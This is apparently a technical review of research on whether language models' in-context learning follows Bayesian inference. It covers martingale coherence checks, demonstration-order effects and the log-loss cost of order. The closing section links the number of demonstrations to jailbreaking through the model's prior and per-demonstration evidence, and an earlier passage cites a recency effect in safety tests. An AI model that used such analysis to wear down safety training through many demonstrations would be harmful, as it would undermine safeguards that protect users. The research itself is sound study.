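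The property also leaves much of the posterior undetermined. As shown earlier, two predictors can agree on the next flip but disagree on the chance of two heads in a row. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that requiring the average prediction to stay constant does not remove this ambiguity.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The martingale property also matters because it allows an experimenter to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about the latent task, in this case the coin's bias, and more data reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the bias exactly, because the coin can still land either way. For a single flip, the two add up to the total variance:

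$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid D) + \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta) \mid D]$$

After seven heads in ten flips, the total uncertainty is 0.222, of which 0.017 is epistemic and 0.205 is aleatoric. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the epistemic part is only 0.0002, but the aleatoric part is still 0.210.

A single prediction gives only the total uncertainty, but data imagined by the model can reveal its parts. If the martingale property holds, a theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that the predictions settle as a continuation grows longer. Different continuations settle at different values, and the spread of those values is the epistemic uncertainty. Statisticians call the distribution of these values the martingale posterior. For an exchangeable predictor, it is the same as the ordinary posterior, which Aswadi and colleagues tried to recover from long continuations.

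Falck and colleagues use their headache trial to show why coherence matters in practice. With results from 50 of the 100 patients, the drug company has a language model fill in the missing 50 many times, to help decide whether to stop early. If the remaining uncertainty is mostly epistemic, results from more patients will reduce it. If it is mostly aleatoric, the company would do better to record something else about each patient, such as a genetic trait. The company cannot rely on this reasoning if the model's predictions drift as it fills in patients. The forecast for patient 51 might even depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

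### Three checks on imagined data

Falck and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure. Their prompt describes the source, states that the data are independent and identically distributed, and lists $n$ observations. The model then continues the list with $m$ more items. For coins and Gaussian data, they collected 200 continuations per setting, shuffled the observations before each one, and discarded continuations with abnormal averages.

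The drift check compares the two halves of each continuation. With $J$ continuations, the statistic is

$$T_1 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\text{mean of first half}_j - \text{mean of second half}_j\big)$$

For Gaussian data they also compared the averages of the squared values, which can reveal a changing spread even when the mean is steady.

A continuation can have a steady average and still be incoherent. Once the 0.8-or-0.5 rule has settled, it produces 71.4% heads at every step, so the drift check finds nothing. But two neighbouring flips are both heads 57% of the time, compared with 51% for two flips far apart. For an exchangeable predictor, these figures would be equal. The correlation check therefore averages

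$$z_i\,(z_{i+1} - z_{i+k})$$

over all positions and continuations, and the result should be close to zero.

Neither statistic will be exactly zero in a finite sample. Falck and colleagues measured how far chance alone could move them by running a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior through the same procedure 300 times and taking the interval that held the middle 95% of its results. The choice of prior hardly mattered. In one setting, using a prior with a mean of about one head in twelve flips changed the interval by only around 0.0001.

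The spread check tests whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate. It estimates the latent parameter from each continuation (for a coin, the share of heads) and takes the interquartile range of the estimates, which is the width of their middle half. When the continuation is half as long as the data, this range should be proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, so four times as many observations should halve it. This check can detect the forgetful predictor that passes the other two checks, because that predictor's spread does not shrink however many flips it is given.

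The spread check is rather insensitive, however. When the continuations are half as long as the data, about two thirds of the variance in a Bayesian's estimates comes from sampling noise and only one third from the posterior. A model that was completely certain of the coin's bias would still have a range about 82% as wide as the Bayesian's.

### Results on coins, Gaussian data and diagnoses

The tests used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some settings, GPT-4. The coins had biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the Gaussian data had a variance of 1. In the diagnosis task, each record stated whether a patient had a fever and whether the patient had a made-up disease, which affected 70% of those with a fever and 30% of the rest. The drift and correlation checks gave these results:

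| Data | Observations | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian interval; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Coins (Llama-2 and Mistral only) | 100 | 1,000 | Larger failures, with a steady drift towards the outcome written as 1 |
| Gaussian, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear failures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
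| Diagnosis (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only) | Patient records | Half as many records | Both models deviated |

The smaller GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, did badly even on short continuations of coin flips. With a Gaussian mean of 0 instead of −1, models often passed the test on short continuations.

GPT-3.5's predictions on the Gaussian data were coherent by these checks, but they did not match any posterior predictive with the stated likelihood. The prompt said that the variance was 1, and a Bayesian who is unsure of the mean must predict with a variance greater than 1, as in the regression experiments. The variance of GPT-3.5's samples was only 0.71.

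Falck and colleagues ran the spread check on a fair coin, the only setting where every model roughly passed the other checks over short continuations. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

### What the failures rule out

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right about the exact claim for exchangeable data, but their results are harder to interpret for weaker claims, such as the one about log loss in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025).

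Small errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and in 63% of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they concentrated on short continuations, removed outliers and looked for stark violations. But on coins, models mostly passed the test with short continuations. The longer test is also stricter. For a fair coin and 200 continuations, chance alone moves the drift statistic by up to about 0.028 with 25 flips but only 0.014 with 100, so a drift of two percentage points would pass the short test and fail the long one. The growing drift over 1,000 flips shows that the problem is real, but someone who thinks the models' predictions are only approximately Bayesian could accept it.

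The Gaussian failures are stronger evidence because they occurred over short continuations. But they may partly reflect the difficulty of writing numbers, since a value such as −1.3 takes several tokens that the model has to relate correctly. Falck and colleagues also worked out how large a violation would matter in practice. For the correlation check, the error should be small compared with $1/n$, the approximate size of the posterior variance, or it will distort the epistemic uncertainty. For 50 observations, they drew a band of acceptable deviations 0.002 wide.

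Instruction tuning may have made predictions less coherent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only tuned models in the study, generally did worst, and GPT-3.5 did worse on coins than GPT-3, which is larger but otherwise similar. Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because untuned models failed too, and GPT-3.5 did best on Gaussian data. GPT-4 was also available only through a chat interface that labels who wrote what, so the experimenters had to paste every item it generated back into the user's message to stop it from distinguishing those items from real data.

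All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The tests used only synthetic data because knowing the source of the data rules out other explanations for a failure, but the results therefore provide little evidence about how much models drift on ordinary tasks.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model may not treat the data as exchangeable. A Bayesian who knows that each flip depends on the one before would be right to use the 0.8-or-0.5 rule, yet would fail the test. Falck and colleagues reply that their prompts state that the data are independent and identically distributed. But a model's predictions may not follow what the prompt states. When Gupta and colleagues told models the bias of a coin, it barely helped. The account by Xie and colleagues also does not assume exchangeable demonstrations, although Falck and colleagues argue that its other assumptions make it behave much like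 an account that does. The failures therefore show that the models are not making Bayesian predictions based on the prompt's description of the data, but they could still be Bayesian under other assumptions.

An unusual prior is a less promising way to reconcile GPT-3.5's predictions with Bayesian inference. The narrow spread after a few flips would require a strong prior close to the true bias, but that prior would also have kept the spread narrow after many flips, and the actual spread was then too wide.

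### Using imagined data despite the failures

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, call the tests "stringent" and argue that the Bayesian view can still be useful when a model fails them. They use examples the model generates to estimate how often its answers will be wrong, but concede that the estimates may be less accurate when the model departs from Bayesian prediction.

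Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use imagined examples to judge whether a model suits a task. The model extends the real demonstrations with imagined ones, and the extended set represents a latent task. The model then generates new examples from this set, and the test compares the probability it assigns to them with the probability it assigns to real examples it has not seen. If the real examples are almost always less probable, the model probably represents the task incorrectly.

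They tried this on Llama-2-7B with two tasks it could do, judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic, and two on which it barely beat guessing. With only ten imagined examples per run, the check distinguished the two groups better than chance at every threshold they tried. A simpler version without the imagined examples also worked fairly well, raising fewer false alarms but missing more of the tasks the model could not do. Much of the check's success therefore doesn't depend on the martingale property, so such success is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian.

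Other researchers try to repair the imagined data before using them. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) accepts that models are only approximately Bayesian over long continuations. Its method encourages the model to generate data in a way that does not depend on order, and filters out continuations that look non-Bayesian.

### Beliefs that settle down

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They asked a model to answer the same question 100 times in a row within one output, each time drawing a letter at random according to its own probabilities. After each letter, they read the model's exact probabilities for the next one, so they did not have to estimate them from samples.

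On CommonsenseQA questions, the average prediction of Llama-3.1-8B drifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this drift to burn-in, the early part of a simulation that statisticians discard. They shortened it by first collecting a few "seed" answers from the same model with an ordinary prompt, then including them in the prompt for repeated answering.

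An average prediction that levels off does not establish coherence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The average for the 0.8-or-0.5 rule also levels off, at 0.714, but its individual predictions never stop jumping between 0.8 and 0.5 and drifting back. A better test is to hold the answers so far fixed and compare the prediction for the next answer with the average prediction several answers later. Kim and colleagues also measured this difference, using only the most probable answer histories, and found that it too fell as answers accumulated.

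This result still differs in kind from the coin results. The imagined data are repeated answers to one question, and the prompt for Llama includes an instruction not to let earlier answers influence later ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same probabilities every time and pass the test without learning anything from the context. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's answers to a question are stable, and provides less evidence about how it learns from demonstrations.

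### Training away the drift

Kim and colleagues also trained models to drift less. Let $\bar{p}_k$ be a model's average prediction for the answer $k$ steps ahead, estimated from several sampled continuations. Their self-consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\Big[-\sum_a \bar{p}_{k_2}(a)\,\ln \bar{p}_{k_1}(a)\Big]$$

Training holds the later prediction, $\bar{p}_{k_2}$, fixed and moves the earlier one towards it. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 now but 0.7 on average five answers later, training raises the 0.5, whether or not A is correct.

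An accompanying theorem covers a model for which the KL divergence between the later and earlier predictions is at most $\varepsilon$, for every pair of steps and every history. The average drift in any quantity between −1 and 1 is then at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, and the probability of any one answer can drift by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ nats, that is seven percentage points. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that predictions at different distances nearly agree and only has to convert this into a limit on drift. It does not guarantee that training will reach a small $\varepsilon$. The theorem also requires training on all pairs of steps, whereas the experiments used pairs no more than six answers apart. Kim and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that the instability occurs only at the start.

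In practice, the training worked. It sharply reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on all three benchmarks, including two that were not in the training data, and adding seed answers reduced it further. The effect on the quality of the answers was more mixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) were:

| Method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, ARC | Calibration error, TinyMMLU |
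|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, one answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| After training, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model has a coherent true belief that it cannot access at the start. The accuracy figures make this doubtful. Without seeds, the belief Llama settled into was correct on only half of the CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 78% when it answered directly. The long prompt asking for random draws may have lowered accuracy, but whatever the cause, the stable belief was less accurate than the direct answer. Seeds probably help because they reintroduce the ordinary answers. The larger OLMo-3.1-32B showed the same pattern, with 56% accuracy without seeds and 75% with five.

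Less drift did not reliably improve calibration either. In OLMo-3-7B with five seeds, training lowered the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.236 to 0.159, but raised it from 0.148 to 0.192 on ARC and from 0.151 to 0.299 on TinyMMLU. These figures are noisy because they come from at most 200 questions per benchmark, but Kim and colleagues agree that coherence does not ensure calibration.

They did not test whether their training would also make a model coherent when it learns from demonstrations. The nearest evidence comes from Falck and colleagues, who fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips with randomly chosen biases. The fine-tuned model followed the martingale property more closely on new coins, but it still failed some of the checks.

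## How to measure the effect of demonstration order

In a reordering test, the experimenter shuffles the demonstrations, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed and compares the predictions. The test requires neither a known prior nor data generated by the model. A Bayesian predictor that treats the demonstrations as exchangeable gives the same prediction for every order, but language models often do not. How strongly this counts against the Bayesian account depends on how much the predictions change and whether the order could have carried information.

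### Early findings with GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured how accurately a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labelled demonstrations. It tested all 24 orders of each of ten sets of demonstrations. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The spread remained large with 16 demonstrations, and sometimes with larger models.

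Much of the order effect came from recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review last, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which measures the bias by replacing the test review with an empty input such as "N/A". The model should favour neither answer for this input, but with one prompt it gave "positive" a probability of 0.618. Calibration divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to one. With this prompt, a review's probability of "positive" would fall from 0.60 to 0.48, so its label would change to negative. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and reduced the differences between prompts.

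Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that large differences between orders remained after calibration. Good orders also did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The rankings of the 24 orders on the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested had a correlation of only 0.05. This low correlation is weak evidence, because the largest model scored about 94% on this task with little variation, so the differences between orders were probably too small to rank them meaningfully.

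Their remedy relies on the tendency of bad orders to make a model give nearly every input the same label. They had the model generate unlabelled inputs, then picked the order that produced the most evenly balanced predicted labels for those inputs. This raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across eleven classification tasks.

Both remedies suit benchmarks with equally common labels, but they could do harm when some labels are more common than others. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on the share of positive reviews and sees three positive and one negative should give "positive" a probability of 0.67 for an empty input. Calibration would remove this legitimate evidence along with the bias.

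### Reordering compared with replacing

More recent measurements show smaller swings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, took ten sets of demonstrations for each task, put each set in ten orders and scored every prompt on 500 questions. They calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across orders of the same set, and across sets arranged by the same reshuffle. In percentage points, averaged over prompts, some of the results were:

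| Models or data | Reordering | Changing the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 models | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| AG News (news topics) | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.39 | 2.20 |

They conclude that order matters about as much as the choice of demonstrations, but the comparison may understate the role of order. The same reshuffle puts unrelated demonstrations in the same position in different sets, so order effects that are specific to a set also inflate the right-hand column. If order effects had nothing in common across sets, the choice of demonstrations alone would account for only $\sqrt{2.25^2 - 1.97^2} \approx 1.1$ points.

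Some of the spread in accuracy across orders is noise, however. Suppose that switching between any two orders changes whether the model is right on a tenth of the questions, but neither order is better overall. Accuracy on 500 questions would still vary across orders with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

Developers can find a good order by testing several on a separate set of questions. For classification, testing 16 to 32 orders was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and using more than about 250 questions did not improve the results. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average order on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the reverse was also true.

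Order matters little in some settings. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the mean loss, and therefore models only which demonstrations a prompt contains. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), however, found large gaps between the best and worst arrangements when models had to process many items in one input and the researchers placed the labels in deliberate patterns. The gap was at least 40 percentage points in every model tested, and around 90 points in Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. These results show that newer models can be very sensitive to order, but the gaps are not comparable with standard deviations over random orders of demonstrations.

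### Longer prompts and moved blocks

More demonstrations might be expected to dilute the effect of order. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, confirm this for classification, but report the opposite for reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes a worked solution. They repeated the reasoning experiments with new demonstrations and five random orders per prompt length. The standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

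| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 (90 for geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Chung and colleagues say that the trend persists, but only Qwen2.5-14B shows steady growth. Five orders are also too few to measure the spread well. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Still, the evidence suggests that order sensitivity does not fade on reasoning tasks, unlike on classification tasks.

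One study suggests that reasoning demonstrations should progress smoothly, like lessons in a course. To test this, the researchers represented each demonstration as an embedding, a vector that captures its meaning, and measured how sharply the path from one embedding to the next turned. Smoother orders tended to produce higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55 between total turning and accuracy. With the same 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% in a smooth order and 72.7% in one with sharp turns. With 128 demonstrations, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%, so the advantage of the smooth order in this comparison fell from 7.7 percentage points to 0.6 as the prompt grew.

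Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept the order fixed and moved the block of five demonstrations to the start or end of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the start or end of the user's message. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of predictions on AG News. The start of the system prompt was the best position on average, though not for every model. Predictions usually changed less in larger models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of predictions in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and under 10% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

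This experiment doesn't test exchangeability, because the demonstrations stay in the same order relative to one another. Moving them changes their position relative to the instructions and the question, and a Bayesian could reasonably interpret a developer's text differently from a user's. The result matters to anyone who writes prompts, but it isn't evidence against the Bayesian account.

### What an order effect refutes

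The reordering results above refute the claim that a model's predictions are exact posterior predictives for exchangeable demonstrations. Equal accuracy across orders would not have established the claim, because reordering can change the probabilities without changing the top answer.

Passing the test proves much less, because any predictor that uses only the counts of past outcomes will pass. For example, a predictor might give heads a probability of 0.9 when most flips so far were heads, 0.1 when most were tails, and 0.5 when the counts are tied. Reordering past flips never changes its next prediction. Yet it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.045 and heads-tails-heads 0.025, so its joint probabilities are not exchangeable and it is not Bayesian in this sense.

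A Bayesian who considers order informative should respond to it. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both rates equally likely at the start, and has a 10% chance of switching between them before each later flip. After heads then tails, the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is 0.46. After tails then heads, it is 0.54. If the coin cannot switch, both orders give 0.5. Bayes' rule therefore requires a recency effect for a source that changes, and the sources of text often do, since stories develop, arguments build on earlier steps and conversations change subject.

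In the GINC experiments, Xie and colleagues put sets of four demonstrations in all 24 orders, and a small transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points across the orders of each set. This variation could come from exact inference, which can itself depend on order in their setting, or from the transformer's errors, since its accuracy was only about 60% even on prompts with 64 longer demonstrations. We can separate these explanations by computing the exact prediction for each order and checking whether the transformer's prediction changes with it.

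### Informative order or artefact

If an experimenter draws demonstrations independently and shuffles them randomly, their order carries no information, so any change in the model's predictions when the order changes is an artefact of the model. If the demonstrations have a natural order, such as by date, the experimenter can compare the model's log loss in that order with its log loss after shuffling. A model that uses the order well should have a higher log loss after shuffling.

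An artefact in this sense could still come from a coherent but mistaken belief that the source changes. Like any new prior, that explanation must be tested on new data. In the switching-coin example, the 10% chance of a switch determines how much more the latest flip counts than the one before it, however many flips there are. If the explanation is right, a switch probability fitted on some prompts must also fit others.

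In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a mechanism that looks more like an imperfect correction for the bias towards late demonstrations than a belief about change. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which labelled sentences with arbitrary words. Some attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) copy labels from matching demonstrations and favour late ones. In Qwen3-4B, about two dozen other heads push against the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the model preferred whichever label came last.

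With twelve demonstrations, the two effects cancel on average, so reordering leaves the mean preference for the correct label unchanged. But on half of the prompts, reordering changes that preference by more than one nat, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to above 0.73. Averaging over prompts can therefore hide most of the effect of order.

Chlon and colleagues altered a model's information about position directly. They kept the weights and words of Qwen2.5-7B's prompts the same and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. In one condition, numbering started again within every demonstration, so none had a number that marked it as early or late. They ran this on a task with exchangeable demonstrations and on one in which the first demonstration had a special meaning:

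| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
| Exchangeable | Restarted | 0.0002 | 0.636 |
| First demonstration is special | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| First demonstration is special | Restarted | 0.0105 | 0.660 |

The change cut the variance about 21-fold on the exchangeable task, so most of the order effect comes from the position numbers. It also ruined the predictions on the other task, where position was part of the task.

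On the exchangeable task, the intervention reduced order sensitivity but did not bring the model closer to the right answers, and the loss rose slightly, by 0.02 nats. If the variance is that of a predicted probability near one half, removing it should have lowered the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the intervention must have damaged the predictions in some other way. This is unsurprising, since ordinary training never includes such position numbers.

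Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin flips, with and without position signals. Without position signals, the variance across orders was zero to numerical precision, as the design guarantees. With any of four standard position encodings, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. They conclude that failures of exchangeability come from the encoding. But even the largest of these variances is thousands of times smaller than Qwen's, although Qwen and these small transformers both use position signals. Position encoding makes order sensitivity possible, and the training data seem to determine how much develops.

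*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) gives this reading some indirect support. It describes a transformer trained for Bayesian prediction that processes its prompt from left to right and has no built-in protection against order effects. The KL divergence between its predictions averaged about 0.0002 across ten orders of the prior datasets in its prompt. This test reordered whole datasets, not single demonstrations.

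### The cost of an order in log loss

Chlon and colleagues use log loss to measure how much order sensitivity costs. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, which does not depend on order, $q^g$ the model's prediction with order $g$, and $\bar{q}$ the average of its predictions over all permitted orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q^g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim b}\big[\ln \bar{q}(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \ln q^g(y)\big]$$

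The left side is the average extra loss from using a single order. The first term on the right is the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions. $J$, the order-averaging gain, is the reduction in log loss from averaging. It is never negative because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Suppose the Bayesian probability is 0.7, one order gives 0.6 and the other gives 0.8. The extra losses are

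$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.0216, \qquad 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.0282$$

and their average is about 0.025 nats. The averaged prediction is exactly 0.7 and has no extra loss, so the whole 0.025 is order-averaging gain.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all orders share. If the two orders give 0.85 and 0.95 instead, the average extra loss is 0.198 nats. Averaging the two predictions removes 0.044 of this, but the other 0.154 remains because both are too high.

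The gain is easy to measure on real questions, since it requires only the model's probabilities and the correct answers. Because it uses nothing else, it cannot show that a model is Bayesian. The identity holds for any model and any target that ignores order, and a model that ignored its demonstrations would have zero gain. The remaining term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar{q})$, measures the distance from Bayes, but computing it requires a known posterior.

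Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. Averaging the predictions across orders lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212, a small but statistically clear gain of 0.0023 nats. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be chance. Order was rarely the problem, since 319 of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong were wrong in every order.

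The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, where averaging over two, four and eight orders gave gains of 0.026, 0.041 and 0.048 nats, again with almost no change in accuracy. An average of $k$ random predictions keeps about $1/k$ of their variance, so it should capture about $1 - 1/k$ of the full gain. If two orders give half the full gain, the full gain is 0.053 nats, and the expected gains are 0.039 for four orders and 0.046 for eight, close to the measured values.

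Reordering retrieved passages instead of demonstrations produced a gain of 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. A small effect of order on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a small effect on other tasks or models.

### When one user sees one order

Chlon and colleagues are right that a model can break exchangeability and still compete with a Bayesian predictor on log loss, and they stress that order sensitivity still adds a quantifiable amount to that loss. But a small average increase does not mean that a typical prediction is close to the Bayesian one.

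Suppose the Bayesian probability is 0.5, and two equally common orders give 0.43 and 0.57. The average extra loss is 0.01 nats, yet one order leads to "no" and the other to "yes". The paper also proves that the mean squared difference between the probabilities from two random orders is at most twice the average extra loss. For a yes-or-no question and a loss of 0.01 nats, this limit allows a typical difference of up to 14 percentage points.

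Averaging over prompts can hide even more. Suppose a model is perfectly Bayesian on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, the correct probability is 0.5, but the model gives 0.05 in one order and 0.95 in the other. Its average extra loss would be about 0.008 nats. A user who meets one of those prompts sees a very confident prediction and can't tell that another order would have reversed it.

The average also applies only if every use gets a new random order. When a developer writes one prompt and serves it to a million people, they all get the same order. If that order is bad, the errors will not cancel across users.

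So a small average increase in log loss from demonstration order supports the claim that a model's log loss is close to a Bayesian's, provided the loss remaining after averaging is also small. It cannot support the claim that nearly all of the model's predictions are close to the posterior predictive. On MMLU it supports neither claim, because nobody has computed the Bayesian answer.

### A protocol for order tests

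The following steps would make the results of an order test interpretable:

1. Decide before testing whether order may carry information. For a test of exchangeability, draw the demonstrations independently, shuffle them at random and state in the prompt that their order is arbitrary.

2. Fix the orders in advance and use the same ones for every model. With four demonstrations, use all 24. With more, 16 random orders are a sensible minimum, because they measure a standard deviation to within roughly 20% and capture about 94% of the averaging gain. Close comparisons need more. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) ranked five scenarios by the diversity of their responses, and two of them changed rank between runs with 3 and 100 orders.

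3. Run the identical prompt several times. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that handle both text and images, subtracts the share of answers that change on repetition from the share that change on reordering. If 12% change after reordering but 5% change anyway, only seven percentage points are an order effect.

4. Report results for individual questions as well as averages: the spread of the correct answer's probability, the share of top answers that change and the results for the worst order. Give the model's accuracy too, since a model that is merely guessing may look very stable.

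5. Report the average log loss of single orders, the log loss of the averaged prediction and the difference between them. If the exact posterior is known, add the KL divergence before and after averaging.

6. Check whether the last demonstration's label predicts the direction of the change. A recency effect is common enough to test for by name, and *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found one in safety tests as well.

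Averaging is appropriate only if all the orders describe the same task. It is wrong for events in sequence, for the steps of a solution, and for prompts in which the first example defines the labels. The gain from averaging can never be negative, so a positive gain does not show that averaging was justified. For example, averaging 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss from 1.86 to 1.47 on a direction-following task, even though order matters in that task.

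When the demonstrations have a natural order, averaging over orders should be compared with that order. Suppose the natural order gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the reverse order gives it 0.3, so the averaged prediction is 0.6. The log loss of the averaged prediction is 0.14 nats lower than the expected loss of a randomly chosen order, but 0.41 nats higher than the loss of the natural order.

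## How to predict the effect of more examples, and what this says about jailbreaking

Under the Bayesian account, each added demonstration raises the probability of the demonstrated behaviour by a predictable amount, which depends on the prior and on how strongly each demonstration favours one latent task over another. Researchers can estimate both by fitting the predicted curve to a real model's behaviour, then check which of them safety training has changed. This matters for jailbreaking because a low prior and weak evidence from each demonstration protect a model to very different degrees.

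### The learning curve for two tasks

Arora and colleagues derive the curve for any number of latent tasks, but two are enough to show its shape. Suppose that the demonstrated task has a prior of $\rho$ and gives each observed example a probability of $P_+$, while its only rival gives the same example a probability of $P_-$. If every demonstration has these same probabilities, the posterior for the demonstrated task after $n$ of them is

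$$w_n = \frac{\rho\,P_+^{\,n}}{\rho\,P_+^{\,n} + (1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,n}}$$

The posterior predictive probability of the next example is the average of $P_+$ and $P_-$ with this posterior as the weight:

$$P(\text{next} \mid n) = w_n P_+ + (1-w_n) P_- = \frac{\rho\,P_+^{\,n+1} + (1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,n+1}}{\rho\,P_+^{\,n} + (1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,n}}$$

With a prior of 0.01 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the curve runs as follows:

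| Demonstrations | Posterior for the demonstrated task | Probability of the next example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The first two demonstrations hardly change the prediction, and the next four change it a great deal, even though each one triples the odds. On a logarithmic scale the odds rise in a straight line:

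$$\ln\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + n\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}$$

The two tasks become equally likely after $\ln 99/\ln 3 \approx 4.2$ demonstrations. More demonstrations can never raise the predicted probability of the example above 0.9, because that is its probability when the task is known with certainty.

Real demonstrations differ in how much they shift the odds. A demonstration that multiplies the odds by nine, followed by one that leaves them unchanged, has the same total effect as two that each triple them. Because demonstrations vary, different prompts reach even odds after different numbers of them, and the average curve over many prompts rises more gradually than the curve for any one prompt. A measured average can therefore look too gradual to fit Bayes' rule even if the model follows the rule on every prompt.

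### The efficiency coefficient

To fit real models, Arora and colleagues replace $n$ with $Kn$, where $K$ is an efficiency coefficient estimated from the data. They do this because a demonstration may contain many tokens and may be more or less informative than the formula assumes. With $K = 0.5$, a model needs twice as many demonstrations as it would under plain Bayes.

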